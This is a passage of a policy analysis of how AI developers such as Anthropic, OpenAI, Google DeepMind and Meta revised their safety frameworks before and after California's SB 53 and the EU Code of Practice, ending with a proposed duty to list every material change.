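The largest loosenings do not fit this explanation. OpenAI made its cuts before the EU finished the Code and California passed its law. Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional on competitors after signing a code that contains no such condition. If companies had mainly been moving promises from their voluntary frameworks into legal documents, Zhu should also have found many relocated commitments, but only eight of the 230 losses were relocations. So far, the evidence for a general decline towards the legal minimum comes mostly from minor procedural promises.

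### Penalties for breaking one's own framework

SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can face a penalty for failing "to comply with" their own framework. If a developer promises to publish test results within thirty days but publishes one set after forty, it has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million. If it had written that it "aims to" publish within thirty days, it would probably owe nothing, and its framework would still cover the required subject.

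The fine alone is a weak incentive. If Alder expects to miss its deadline one time in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000 per deadline. Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion when Gallagher wrote, a rate at which it takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The publicity from a lawsuit and its legal costs could matter more than the fine, especially to lawyers choosing between "will" and "aims to" when drafting a framework.

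Companies added more commitments after SB 53 took effect, which suggests that fear of being penalized for breaking them was not the main influence. Zhu counts 52 additions in the six revisions before 2026 and 121 in the six after (64 without Meta). However, Anthropic's 26 additions are in its voluntary policy, where breaking a promise probably carries no penalty. Fear of penalties may also affect what companies leave out, which a comparison of versions cannot show.

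The EU's approach creates less of this problem. Its fines are for breaching the AI Act, and a vague framework could be evidence of a breach because the Code requires measurable tiers. A company that promises less under the Code may therefore increase its legal risk. This depends on whether the AI Office is willing to judge a framework's quality, and it has only just begun asking questions.

### Before and after January 2026

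Zhu compared revisions made before and after 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Companies weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 78% of the changes before that date (113 of 144) and 72% of those after it (117 of 162). On the strict measure, the share of changes that companies did not fully announce rose from 60% to 67%. Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from these differences, though they could suggest that the law made frameworks slightly stricter and revisions less transparent.

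OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later one. The table, calculated from Zhu's counts, separates the three developers with revisions both before and after the date.

| Developer | Weakening, before | Weakening, after | Strict silence, before | Strict silence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 93% | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 74% | 38% | 75% | 48% |
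| xAI | 59% | 71% | No account | No account |
| These three together | 74% | 78% | 61% | 63% |
| All seven developers | 78% | 72% | 60% | 67% |

For these three companies together, weakening became slightly more common. The fall from 78% to 72% therefore happened because the mix of companies revising their frameworks changed. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also moved in opposite directions on both measures, although they are subject to the same laws.

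The rise in silence could easily be due to chance. It is based on three earlier revisions and five later ones. Of the 56 ways to choose which three of the eight count as earlier, 11 (20%) give a rise at least as large as the observed one.

The date is also a poor dividing line. xAI's revision of 30 December 2025 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 both count as "before", although xAI probably wrote its revision with SB 53 in mind and Google DeepMind's came out after the Code. Anthropic's version 3.0 counts as "after", but SB 53's duty to justify changes may apply only to its compliance framework. Naver, a Korean company that has not signed the Code, may not have been subject to either duty. Leaving out Anthropic and Naver does not change the result much, as the later silence rate is then 66%. None of the revisions came after 2 August 2026, so the comparison can't show whether enforceable EU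 law makes a difference.

The public record gives no sign that the companies that signed the Code tightened their frameworks more than Meta, which did not sign. Of the 123 changes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have made to existing commitments since January 2026, 95 (77%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 46% of Meta's changes. Without Anthropic, the signatories' figure is 62%. Meta also added more commitments than the four signatories combined. This comparison doesn't establish the Code's effect, including whether signing makes a company loosen its framework, because Meta is a single company, SB 53 also influenced Meta's text, and the signatories may have put stricter promises in documents that only the AI Office receives.

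### Competition and US federal policy

Competition explains the most important loosenings better than the laws do. OpenAI added its relative-risk clause three months before the EU published the Code, and Google DeepMind added its own a week before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for ending the unconditional pause, and Gallagher quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, describing competitors as "blazing ahead".

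She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced returns. The prediction fits the pause commitments well but fits the April 2026 revisions by Google DeepMind and Meta less well, because both companies strengthened more commitments than they weakened while competition remained intense.

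Federal policy could have weakened the effect of state law. On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A company that expected Congress to override SB 53 would have had less reason to write a stricter framework for California.

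The timing does not support this as a major cause. Microsoft and Anthropic had already revised their frameworks in February, and the next two revisions, by Meta and Google DeepMind, were among the strictest in Zhu's data. Only xAI's revision in June fits the idea that companies relaxed their frameworks after the announcement. Companies may have anticipated the White House's position earlier, but that explanation could be offered for almost any policy. Federal pressure may matter more for enforcement in Europe. According to Newsit, President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions.

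### A duty to list every material change

Both laws already require developers to explain their revisions, but Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a justification can give the reason for a change without identifying each commitment that changed. A general line in a changelog can also satisfy the duty to describe "how" the text changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. In its entry about "adjusting" its schedule, Microsoft would then have to say that it had halved the number of discussions.

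The duty would take little effort to meet. The revisions that came with an account averaged 49 material changes, so at ten minutes per change, a typical list would take about eight hours to write. Most of the work would be agreeing on what counts as material, because SB 53 uses the phrase "material modification" without defining it. If regulators left the definition to developers, a company could omit a change by deciding it was immaterial. Zhu's six elements would be a good starting point for regulators to define the term.

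Zhu would also accept a marked-up text as compliance. This would weaken the proposal, because readers would still have to find the edits that matter and work out whether each makes the framework stricter or looser. Some changes, such as Meta's new rule for high-risk models, are not simply one or the other. For these, showing the old and new wording side by side would be more useful than a label.

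A list would not stop a company from loosening its framework. It might even encourage vaguer commitments, because a company that has to report each loosening has one more reason to avoid precise promises. But the list would probably add little to the embarrassment of breaking a precise promise, and critics already find the most important changes without one. It would mainly help by revealing smaller changes that few people have time to look for.

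Regulators could also close two gaps in the proposal. They could extend the duty to companion documents, so that moving a promise between documents would not hide a change in its wording. They could also require developers to keep old versions online, which Anthropic has not done for its compliance framework. California's ban on misleading statements might already give the duty some force, since a list that left out a major loosening could be misleading.
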